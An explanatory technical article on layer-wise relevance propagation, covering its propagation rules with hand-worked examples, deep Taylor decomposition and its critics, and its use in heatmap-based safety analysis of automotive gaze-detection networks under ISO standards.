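# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its use in the safety analysis of deep networks

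## Neural networks, heatmaps and safety analysis

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving every neuron and input feature a share of it. This share, called relevance, can be positive or negative. When the input is an image, the features are usually pixels, and drawing their relevance scores as colours produces a heatmap. A group based mainly in Berlin introduced LRP in 2015. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues used it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) to sort the errors of deep neural networks (DNNs, networks with many layers) by cause. They worked with IEE, which supplies sensing systems to carmakers and has to show that its products are safe.

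### How an image network computes a score

One of IEE's systems estimates where a driver is looking. A camera on the instrument panel photographs the driver, and a first network finds landmarks on the face, which software uses to crop the picture to the eyes. Two more networks, one per eye, then assign the gaze to one of eight classes, such as TopLeft, TopCenter or MiddleRight. Each gaze network is feed-forward, meaning that it passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction and outputs scores.

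A layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant known as the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. If a_j stands for the activations coming in, w_jk for the weight between neurons j and k, and b_k for the bias, then with the most common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, neuron k produces

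a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k).

ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron has incoming activations 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and −2, and bias 0.2. Its sum is 1.5 − 2 + 0.2 = −0.3, so its activation is 0. If the second incoming activation drops to 0.5, the sum becomes 0.7, and so does the neuron's activation. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers, any number of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and there would be little to explain. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the network's outputs agree with the labels on a large set of example images.

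In a dense layer, every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives activations from only a small patch, perhaps three by three positions, and all the neurons that detect the same pattern share one set of weights. These weights form a small filter that the layer applies at every position of the image, so the activations keep a spatial arrangement, with high values where the pattern occurs. Image networks typically begin with many convolutional layers and end with one or a few dense ones.

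The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, with no ReLU, and the activation of that neuron is the class score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Explanation methods commonly start from the score before softmax, because the probability mixes the evidence for one class with the evidence for all the others. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 5 and 4. A class's probability can also rise when its own score is unchanged and another class's score falls.

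### Two questions about one prediction

One way to explain a single prediction is to score the input features, giving each pixel a number for how much it mattered. "Mattered" can mean at least two things here: how much the network's score would change if the pixel were slightly altered, or how much of the score the network actually gave comes from that pixel.

Gradients and decompositions can rank the same features differently, even in a model with only two features. Let the score be f = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, and let the input be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 8, so that f = 2 + 4 = 6. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each feature, and it measures how sensitive the score is to changes in each one. It is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so by this measure the first is four times as important. A decomposition divides the score itself among the features. The first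 feature contributes 2 of the 6 points and the second contributes 4, so the order reverses. If x₁ were 0, its gradient would still be 2, but it would contribute nothing to the score.

The gradient depends on the unit in which an input is measured, and the contribution depends on where zero is placed. If x₂ is 8 and its weight is 0.5, it contributes 4 to the score. In units a tenth the size, its value becomes 80 and its weight 0.05, so the gradient is ten times smaller but the contribution is still 4. If the zero point is moved to 8 instead, the value and the contribution both become 0, the score gains a constant of 4, and the gradient doesn't change. In an image where 0 encodes black, a black pixel therefore contributes nothing to a linear score, even though the darkness of a pupil may be what reveals the direction of a gaze.

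Once the zero point is fixed, the decomposition is obvious in a linear model, but not in one with a ReLU. Consider f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both features equal to 1. The score is 1, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to 0, so each feature appears to account for the whole score. Multiplying each feature by its derivative gives 1 and 1, which add up to twice the score. An equal split seems fair, but the function does not determine the split, so one has to adopt a rule. LRP is a family of such rules, which work on one layer at a time.

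Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draw the same distinction with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Sensitivity analysis, their measure of change, scores pixel i by the size of its derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. It would mark the flowers because changing those pixels to reveal more of the bird would raise the "rooster" score, even though the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The LRP heatmap marks the red comb and wattle. Samek and Müller are among LRP's inventors, and the rooster is an illustration they chose, so it shows that the pixels to which the score is sensitive can differ from those that are evidence for it, but not that LRP identifies the evidence correctly.

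A decomposition can also separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Samek and colleagues show a text that a network correctly assigned to a medical newsgroup. Words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" received positive relevance, while "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which point towards a newsgroup about space, received negative relevance. Sensitivity analysis did not separate them because it discards the sign of the derivative. Keeping the sign would not have helped, since it shows only whether more of a feature would raise the score. Samek and colleagues regard conservation as the central property of LRP, meaning that the relevance scores in each layer, from the last down to the pixels, add up to the output score.

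### Heatmaps before 2015

Heatmaps for image networks already existed when LRP appeared. The simplest was the gradient map, which colours each pixel by the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, using the same algorithm as training, but the result tends to look noisy. For a picture of a volcano, Samek and colleagues found large values scattered over the empty sky.

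Deconvolution, the main alternative, starts from a chosen neuron and runs the layers in reverse, applying each filter backwards and keeping only positive signals, to produce a pixel pattern that resembles whatever activated the neuron. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal at every neuron whose ReLU was off when the network processed the image. The resulting pictures are sharper than gradient maps, but their values are not shares of the score. Fahmy and colleagues used neither method, arguing that both leave most of the heatmap empty and only partly explain the result.

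### What the safety standards ask

A supplier like IEE needs explanations because its engineers must carry out a safety analysis before its component goes into a car. They look for conditions in which the component could contribute to harm, judge how likely and severe that harm would be, and design countermeasures. For a gaze detector, a countermeasure might be adding a second sensor of another type or withholding the gaze estimate when the picture is too poor to support one. Two international standards govern most of this work and divide it by the source of the danger.

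The older one, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out its concept phase, which begins with a definition of the system and continues with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the situations in which a malfunction would be dangerous, classify each one, and derive safety goals that the design must meet. Slides from the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, show the three factors behind the classification: the severity of the possible harm, exposure (how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (how well the people involved could still avert the harm). Together they determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines four levels, from A, with the least stringent requirements,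 to D, with the most. Less critical functions get no level and fall under ordinary quality management.

A neural network fits this scheme badly. Suppose the gaze network outputs TopLeft when the driver is looking to the right. The chip may be sound, the software may work as its programmers intended, and the weights may be those that training produced. Nothing has then malfunctioned, but the network is not good enough for that picture. ISO 26262 explicitly excludes this kind of error, as ISO states that the standard's scope "does not address the nominal performance" of such systems.

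ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in what designers specified or in what the technology can do. It gives machine learning as an example and lists insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms among the causes of hazards it covers. Engineers must look for potential insufficiencies and for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances of a driving scenario that activate an insufficiency. They must then estimate whether the system's response is acceptable, modify or restrict the function if it is not, and evaluate the remaining risk, first in known hazardous scenarios and then in unknown ones. The work continues after sale, with observation of cars on the road.

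One of the standard's examples is close to IEE's product. ISO (2022) describes a highway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, with a camera to detect inattention. Harm occurs only when one triggering condition makes the assistant follow a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention, and a second triggering condition makes the camera miss the inattention. The camera doesn't steer, but its failure removes a safeguard against the assistant's errors, so its triggering conditions belong in the analysis too.

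A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), deals specifically with AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard, and it extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. The document includes a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a safety life cycle with an analysis of the datasets, guidance on building a reasoned argument that a system is safe, and a clause on the safety analysis of AI systems, part of which starts from test results. It leaves hazard analysis for the whole vehicle to the two older standards. According to ISO, the specification focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

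All three documents are current and under revision. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, published in December 2018. A third edition is in preparation. A working group has drafted its Part 7, which covers production, operation, service and decommissioning, and the comment period for that draft has closed. ISO published the first full edition of ISO 21448 in June 2022, replacing the provisional 2019 version that Fahmy and colleagues cite. According to ISO, study of a working draft for the next edition began in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, which ISO marked for revision in February 2026.

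### Why average accuracy is not enough

Engineers usually judge a network by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training, and counting the correct answers. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 allowed suppliers to set a target for that figure. But as Fahmy and colleagues report, it also warned that a numerical target is not enough, and that engineers remain liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set.

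Their gaze network shows how an average can hide errors in rare cases. Real photographs of drivers are expensive to collect and label, so the researchers generated eye images with a simulator called UnityEyes, which can automatically label each image with its true gaze angle. The simulator picks the horizontal angle of the head uniformly at random between 160 degrees (turned right) and 220 degrees (turned left). Only a small fraction of the images therefore lie close to either limit, where one eye is barely visible and the prediction may well be wrong.

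Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose that a network gets every image in the outermost degree on each side wrong and 99 per cent of the rest right. Those two degrees out of sixty hold about 333 of 10,000 test images, or 3 per cent. The network makes roughly 430 errors in all, so its accuracy is close to 96 per cent. Yet it fails every time a driver turns that far to one side, perhaps to check for a car alongside. This may happen more or less often on the road than in 3 per cent of cases, because that share reflects a simulator setting and not the habits of drivers. Knowing that 4 per cent of images fail is therefore of almost no use in the safety analysis. If engineers know that the system fails when the head is turned beyond a certain angle, they have a triggering condition and can estimate its frequency and design a countermeasure.

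In this example, more than three quarters of the errors have the same cause, but somebody still has to notice it. Engineers would test each head angle separately only if they already suspected that it mattered, and real photographs come without a record of such parameters. Heatmaps can help engineers find the cause. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a network that labels most female doctors as nurses because its training images contained too few of them. An engineer who looks through the heatmaps of the misclassified images may see that many highlight long hair, infer the cause, and retrain the network with better-chosen images.

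Inspecting hundreds of heatmaps by eye is slow, and an engineer can easily overlook a cause that affects only a few of them. HUDD, a method that Fahmy and colleagues built on LRP, uses a clustering algorithm to group the heatmaps, so that even a small group of similar failures comes to the engineer's attention. It can do this only for conditions that appear in the test set. For example, the simulator never draws a head turned to 230 degrees, so there are no errors from that condition to inspect.

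## 2015: passing relevance back from the output to the pixels

A linear model's score is a sum with one term per input, so each term is that input's share of the score. Bach, Binder and colleagues applied this idea to every neuron of a deep network in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They start from the score of one class, before softmax, and treat it as the relevance of that class's output neuron. They divide this relevance among the neurons that feed the output, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum. The relevance of each of those neurons is the total of the shares it receives from the layer above, and they divide it among that neuron's inputs in the same way, continuing layer by layer down to the pixels.

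*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) credits Landecker and colleagues with proposing this kind of propagation for hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues later introduced it for deep convolutional networks and stated the conditions that a propagation rule should meet.

### Conservation

Let R_k be the relevance of neuron k, and let R_j←k be the part of it that goes to neuron j in the layer below. Bach and colleagues require each neuron to pass on exactly the relevance it has:

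Σ_j R_j←k = R_k.

They also require its relevance to equal the sum of what it receives from above:

R_j = Σ_k R_j←k.

If both conditions hold at every neuron, the total is the same in every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_j R_j = … = Σ_i R_i,

where f(x) is the class score and the last sum runs over the input features. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit. As much current leaves each junction as enters it, so the current that flows into the circuit also flows out of it.

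Bach and colleagues define LRP as any rule that satisfies these conditions. They also showed that a rule can satisfy them and still give misleading results. Their counterexample divides a linear model's score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. If the contributions are 8 and −3, the score is 5, and the features receive about 3.64 and 1.36. The total is correct, but the second feature, which lowered the score, now looks like evidence for the class. They therefore also wanted the sign of a feature's relevance to show whether it is evidence for or against the class.

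### The basic rule, worked by hand

The contribution of neuron j to neuron k is its activation times the weight between them, z_jk = a_j w_jk. Neuron k adds up these contributions and its bias to get z_k = Σ_j z_jk + b_k, the number that goes into its ReLU. The basic rule is

R_j←k = (z_jk / z_k) · R_k.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show how it works. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and let

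h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3,

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1,

f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5.

The output neuron has relevance 5. Its two contributions are 2 × 3 = 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so h₁ receives 6/5 of the relevance, which is 6, and h₂ receives −1/5 of it, which is −1.

The next step divides each hidden neuron's relevance between the inputs in proportion to their contributions. x₁ and x₂ contributed 1 and 2 to h₁, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. They contributed 2 and −1 to h₂, which sum to 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. In total, x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 5, so the relevance sums to 5 in the input layer, as it does in every other layer.

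The second input receives positive relevance through h₂ because it reduced the activation of h₂, a neuron that lowers the score. The first input raised the score by 2 through h₁ and lowered it by 2 through h₂, so its two shares of relevance cancel.

The formula contains no term for the ReLU. Bach and colleagues point out that once a neuron's relevance is known, it can be divided in the same way whatever the neuron's activation function. The function still affects how much relevance the neuron receives from the next layer, because it determines the neuron's activation. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance. In a network whose only activation function is ReLU, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input.

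### Biases and small denominators

The bias b_k is part of z_k, but it isn't an input, so there is nothing below it to receive its share of the relevance. Under the basic rule, the inputs of neuron k together receive R_k · (1 − b_k/z_k). If the contributions add up to 4 and the bias is 1, a fifth of the neuron's relevance is lost. If the contributions add up to 6 and the bias is −1, the inputs receive 6/5 of the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the difference over the inputs where exact conservation matters. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) gives another option, which is to train the network with all biases fixed at zero. Otherwise, the relevance scores only approximately add up to the output, as Koenen and Wright observe in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

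Small denominators cause a different problem. Suppose a neuron without a bias has contributions of 10 and −9.9, so its sum is 0.1. If its relevance is 1, the basic rule sends 100 to one input and −99 to the other. These still add to 1, so conservation does not prevent such large values. Koenen and Wright warn that they can accumulate in very deep networks until the computer's number format has trouble representing them.

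The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

R_j←k = z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k,

where sign(z_k) is 1 if z_k is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. Without a bias, the relevance that leaves the neuron is smaller than under the basic rule by the factor |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε). Neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel therefore lose the most. The relevance they lose goes to no input at all, and if ε is very large, hardly any reaches the pixels.

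In the hand-worked network, setting ε = 1 shows the effect. The output neuron passes on 5/6 of its relevance, h₁ 3/4 and h₂ 1/2. The inputs receive 0.42 and 2.92, which sum to 3.33 instead of 5. Koenen and Wright note that this loss can be useful, because the explanation becomes sparser and less noisy as ε grows.

### Separating positive and negative contributions

Bach and colleagues also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance among the positive contributions and among the negative contributions separately. With z⁺ for the positive part of a contribution and z⁻ for the negative part, the rule is

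R_j←k = (α · z_jk⁺ / Σ_j z_jk⁺ − β · z_jk⁻ / Σ_j z_jk⁻) · R_k,

with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. This is the notation of Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The 2015 paper has a plus sign between the two terms and requires α + β = 1, so its β = −1 is the same setting as β = 1 here.

All the terms in each denominator have the same sign, so they cannot cancel and each fraction lies between 0 and 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with relevance R sends 2R to the inputs that raised its sum and −R to those that lowered it. Bach and colleagues say this fixed ratio is why the heatmaps they made with these values are mostly positive.

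With α = 1 and β = 0 the second term disappears, leaving the z-plus rule:

R_j←k = (z_jk⁺ / Σ_j z_jk⁺) · R_k.

Negative contributions receive no relevance. If the class score is positive, every relevance score in the network is therefore zero or positive, so the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class.

Biases absorb no relevance in this form because it omits them from the denominators, whereas the 2015 formula includes them there and so still loses some relevance to them. Bach and colleagues introduce the 2015 rule as a method that "does not leak relevance", but it avoids only the loss to ε.

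To conserve relevance, α − β must equal 1, and each neuron with relevance to pass on must have at least one positive contribution and, if β is above zero, at least one negative contribution. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output neuron sends 10 to h₁ and −5 to h₂, which add up to the score of 5. But h₁ then sends 20 to its inputs, because it has no negative contribution to receive the balancing −10. The inputs end up with −3.33 and 18.33, a total of 15, which is three times the score. The z-plus rule needs only a positive contribution, and an active ReLU neuron always has one unless its bias alone activated it.

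| Rule | Relevance of h₁ and h₂ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Total at the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 and −1 | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 5 and −0.83 | 0.42 and 2.92 | 3.33 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 10 and −5 | −3.33 and 18.33 | 15 |
| z-plus | 5 and 0 | 1.67 and 3.33 | 5 |

### Two explanations that both conserve the score

The basic rule and the z-plus rule both satisfy conservation in this network, since each distributes exactly 5 points. Conservation therefore can't be used to choose between them, even though the basic rule assigns x₁ none of the score and the z-plus rule assigns it a third.

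Removing one input at a time doesn't show which rule is right either. If x₁ becomes 0, h₁ falls to 2, h₂ falls to 0 and the score drops from 5 to 4, so x₁ seems to be worth 1 point. If x₂ becomes 0 instead, the score drops to 0, so x₂ seems to be worth all 5. These effects add up to 6, more than the score itself, and match neither rule. The basic rule misses the effect of x₁ because it treats h₂ as if it could fall below zero, which the ReLU prevents.

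In other networks, the z-plus rule gives relevance to an input that doesn't affect the output. Consider f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁). When neither input is negative, f equals x₂, so x₁ has no effect. If both inputs are 1, the basic rule gives x₁ a relevance of 0 and x₂ the whole score of 1. The z-plus rule ignores the neuron that subtracts x₁, so it gives each input 0.5.

The label "LRP" alone therefore doesn't fully describe a heatmap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point about all methods that divide a score among features. They argue that every such method makes assumptions, that the conservation rule is one of the choices that determine the result, and that researchers should report these choices with the heatmap.

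The choice of rule also makes a measurable difference in large networks. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), Binder, Montavon and colleagues computed heatmaps for 5,000 photographs each from ImageNet and MIT Places. They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with those of highest relevance, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. On both collections it fell fastest with the epsilon rule at ε = 1, followed by the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and then the z-plus rule. In the same year, Samek and colleagues praised α = 2 and β = 1 for producing "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", so the heatmaps that look best evidently aren't always the ones that best identify the influential pixels.

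### Internal heatmaps and the cost of a backward pass

The same rule works for convolutional layers, where each neuron sends relevance only to the patch of the previous layer from which it received activations. Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small patch. Bach and colleagues sent all the relevance at these layers to the neuron that supplied the largest value. They let relevance pass unchanged through normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

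Montavon and colleagues break the z-plus rule down into four calculations per layer:

z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺

s_k = R_k / z_k

c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ s_k

R_j = a_j c_j

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Calculating z_k is an ordinary forward step through the layer without its negative weights and bias. Calculating c_j is the operation that training uses to send derivatives backwards. Software libraries have fast routines for both.

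LRP therefore needs little computation. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, found that it takes only about three times as long as running the network once. On VGG-16, a widely used image network, LRP produced 204 explanations per second on a graphics processor. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again for each, produced 2.4. Integrated gradients, which averages derivatives over a series of altered inputs, produced 5.8. The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to compare thousands of images rather than explain one. LRP needs access to the network's weights and layers, whereas occlusion works with any system that returns a score.

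To reach the pixels, LRP must calculate the relevance of every neuron on the way. Fahmy and colleagues call the matrix of these scores for one hidden layer and one input an internal heatmap. Obtaining it requires no calculation beyond the backward pass, which can stop as soon as it reaches that layer.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events …* that, for a convolutional layer, this matrix has one column for each filter and one row for each position where the layer applies the filters. One layer they used for HUDD had 169 positions and 256 filters, giving 43,264 relevance scores per image. Such a matrix is hard for a person to read, but a program can easily compare it with another image's matrix.

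An internal heatmap reflects how later layers used each neuron's response, whereas the layer's activations show only how strong the response was, as Bach and colleagues emphasise. In the hand-worked network, the hidden activations are 3 and 1. The internal heatmap under the basic rule is (6, −1), which shows that the second neuron reduced the output. Under the z-plus rule it is (5, 0), which no longer shows this. Fahmy and colleagues' formula for HUDD counts only positive weights, so their internal heatmaps also don't show which neurons reduced the output.

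### Tests on bag-of-words classifiers

In 2015, bag-of-words classifiers were still serious rivals to neural networks in image classification, and Bach and colleagues applied LRP to both. A bag-of-words classifier measures the texture or colour of many small regions and compares each region with a vocabulary of typical patterns, known as visual words. It then summarises the image by how strongly each word is present and calculates a score from that summary. Bach and colleagues worked backwards through these stages, dividing the score among the visual words, then among the regions that matched them, and finally spreading each region's relevance evenly over its pixels. For some classifiers, they could only approximate the division among visual words.

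In one test, Bach and colleagues used artificial pictures of polygons and circles to train a classifier to recognise whether a tile of 102 by 102 pixels contained a polygon, without telling it where the shapes were. In a larger test picture, pixels near polygons received positive relevance, those near circles weakly negative relevance, and empty areas stayed close to zero. This is a good result because the difference between the classes was known in advance. However, the heatmap was coarse because the regions were up to 36 pixels wide and relevance spilled over the edges of the shapes.

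The heatmaps for photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2009 competition suggested what the classifiers had learned. Faces and hands scored highly for the class "person". Blue sky appeared to count in favour of "airplane", while the tail of the plane consistently counted against it. The "cat" classifier responded to fur, and also to wood and plaster of a similar texture and colour. An engineer would want to know about such associations, but Bach and colleagues inferred them from a small number of pictures and did not check, for instance, whether the "airplane" score fell when they changed the colour of the sky.

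### Tests on neural networks

Bach and colleagues began their neural network experiments with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They encoded black as 1 and white as −1 so that blank areas could also contribute to a score. One of their networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each and classified 99.2 per cent of the digits correctly. They explained its outputs using the basic rule without ε, because ε absorbs relevance, especially when the class being explained is not the digit's own.

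The heatmaps also assigned relevance to missing strokes. When Bach and colleagues computed relevance for the class "4" on an image of a 4, the blank gap at the top received strong positive relevance, since a stroke there would turn the digit into a 9. The same gap received negative relevance for the class "9". In an image of a 3, the absence of strokes on the left contributed to the score for "3", since strokes there would have made it an 8. The results were similar in networks with a different activation function.

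Bach and colleagues introduced pixel-flipping to check these explanations. The procedure changes black pixels to white and white pixels to black in order of relevance, while the researcher tracks the network's prediction. They tested it on about a thousand 3s and a thousand 4s. The prediction for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, and very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Many of the influential pixels lay outside the digit, and flipping the highest-scoring of these turned 3s into 8s. Binder and colleagues later adapted the procedure for photographs.

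They also computed relevance for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted against it. When the images showed 3s and the wrong class was "8", the network began to classify them as 8s after a certain number of flips. The effect was weaker when the images showed 4s and the wrong class was "9". The score for "9" rose moderately, but the images turned into noisy blobs on a stick that were not clearly 9s.

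Pixel-flipping shows that the ranking of the pixels is related to the network's behaviour. It does not test the amount of relevance assigned to each pixel, because any two heatmaps that rank the pixels identically get the same result. Bach and colleagues called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and acknowledged that digits were a somewhat favourable test of their method, since a network learns them well and may rely on the same shapes as people do.

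The paper's last experiments used a network already trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition. It needed no retraining, and an ordinary processor could produce the heatmaps. For a black widow spider, relevance was concentrated on the head, parts of the legs and the red spots. For a tabby cat, it fell on the fur and also on the road beneath, which had a similar colour and texture. A boldly patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance, so the heatmaps did not simply trace every strong edge. They were finely detailed and contained much negative relevance with ε = 0.01, and became coarser and more positive with ε = 100.

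The method's heatmaps failed to single out the object in two photographs of toilet paper. The network's scores for that class were low, and Bach and colleagues expected a poor classifier to yield poor heatmaps. This is a problem for explaining errors, because the images of most interest are those on which the network does badly.

They also named two weaknesses in the method itself. Because LRP works on one layer at a time, some relevance might reach a dead end in the lower layers and be scattered at random. They also had no mathematical derivation for dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions, and had chosen this rule because it seemed sensible.

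## 2016 to 2019: a theory for the rules, and a rule for each kind of layer

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to supply the missing derivation for LRP's rules. Their theory appeared in a journal in 2017 and became the usual mathematical argument for LRP. By 2019, many users had moved to applying several rules within one network.

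### Deep Taylor decomposition

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen reference point. To first order, it takes the function's value at that point and adds, for each input, the derivative there times the distance from the point:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i).

Here x is the image and x̃ is the reference point. If the score at x̃ is zero, x̃ is a root point, and the sum equals the score at x apart from the approximation error. Each term belongs to one pixel and can serve as that pixel's relevance. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred. The trees and the sky are the same in both pictures, so they receive no relevance.

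For a whole network, such a root is hard to find. The search is slow and may fail, and the nearest root may differ from the image only by changes too small for a person to see. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. They begin by treating the relevance of neuron k as a function of its incoming activations:

R_k = c_k · max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k),

where c_k is a positive constant. For an output neuron with a positive score, the relevance is the score itself, so c_k is 1.

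To find a root point, they start at the actual activations and move in some direction v until the relevance reaches zero. The root is then ã_j = a_j − t · v_j. Since the neuron's sum z_k must fall to zero there, t = z_k / Σ_j v_j w_jk. The neuron stays active all the way to the root, so its ReLU changes nothing and the first-order expansion is exact. The derivative with respect to input j is c_k w_jk, and multiplying it by the distance t · v_j gives that input's share:

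R_j←k = (v_j w_jk / Σ_j v_j w_jk) · R_k.

Only the direction v remains to choose. Activations that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so Montavon and colleagues want a root without negative values. They shrink the inputs that have positive weights and leave the others alone, which means that v_j = a_j where w_jk is positive and v_j = 0 elsewhere. The formula then becomes

R_j←k = (a_j w_jk⁺ / Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺) · R_k,

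which is the z-plus rule. The derivation requires that no bias be positive. Under that condition the neuron's sum must reach zero at some point while its positive contributions shrink.

Pixels need other directions, because they can take negative values or have fixed limits. If any value is possible, one can move straight to the nearest root, in the direction v_j = w_jk. The shares are then proportional to the squared weights, and this is called the w² rule. If pixel j must lie between l_j and h_j, Montavon and colleagues move towards the image that gives the neuron its lowest sum, with pixels at their lowest value where the weight is positive and at their highest where it is negative. The shares under this zᴮ rule (B for "box") are proportional to a_j w_jk − l_j w_jk⁺ − h_j w_jk⁻. With black at 0 and white at 1, a black pixel with a negative weight receives positive relevance, because a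 brighter pixel would have reduced the neuron's sum. The zᴮ rule can therefore give relevance to a black pupil, which the basic rule cannot do with this encoding.

The second hidden neuron of the hand-worked network, h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂), shows how much depends on the direction. With inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, its activation is 1. Suppose its relevance is also 1.

| Rule | Root point (x₁, x₂) | Shares of x₁ and x₂ |
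|---|---|---|
| Basic (all inputs shrink together) | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 |
| z-plus | (0.5, 2) | 1 and 0 |
| w² | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| zᴮ, with values from 0 to 3 | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.8 and 0.2 |

All four expansions are exact, and the shares always add up to 1. Every point with x₂ = 4x₁ is a root of this neuron. Expanding around (1, 4), for example, would give x₂ all the relevance and x₁ none.

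### From one neuron to a deep network

Below the output layer, c_k is not exactly constant, because the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on everything above it. Samek and colleagues explain why it may be nearly constant. Under the z-plus rule, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a sum over the neurons above, and each term of that sum contains another sum over many activations. A change in one activation therefore has little effect on the total. The argument depends on the layers being wide. In the hand-worked network, the factor for h₁ under the z-plus rule is f/h₁, or 5/3, but it would drop to 1 if h₁ fell to 1 while h₂ stayed the same.

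Montavon and colleagues also tried to avoid the assumption by training a small extra model to predict the relevance of hidden neurons. On handwritten digits, this produced heatmaps about as good as those that relied on a constant factor, so they used the training-free version for large networks.

In the digit experiments, a network had to output 100 if a picture contained a 0, 1, 2 or 3 beside a distracting higher digit, and 0 if it did not. Deep Taylor decomposition placed most of the relevance on the correct digit and conserved the total. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large part of the relevance. On photographs, deep Taylor decomposition marked a shark's dorsal fin and a motorbike's wheels, but it assigned much of the relevance to the background when sheep stood in front of something of the same colour.

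The paper's supplement compares these heatmaps with ones from the older LRP rules. The older rules gave sharper heatmaps with less relevance on unimportant areas, although the best settings differed between networks. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this advantage to future work.

### Does the theory justify the rules?

Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it conserves the score and contains no negative relevance. They note that a heatmap can meet both conditions by spreading the score evenly over the image, or by assigning all of it to the first pixel. They think no list of properties can fully specify a meaningful heatmap, so getting one also depends on the choice of algorithm.

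Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this algorithm does not narrow the choice enough. They consider what happens to the root points when the input changes slightly. If the root points stay where they are, the layer-by-layer expansion collapses into a single one. Apart from any relevance left at the root point, input i then receives

R_i = ∂f/∂x_i · (x_i − x̃_i),

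which is the ordinary gradient times the distance from the root, so working through the layers has added nothing. If the root points move with the input, as those of the z-plus rule do, the relevance also depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points could justify any heatmap.

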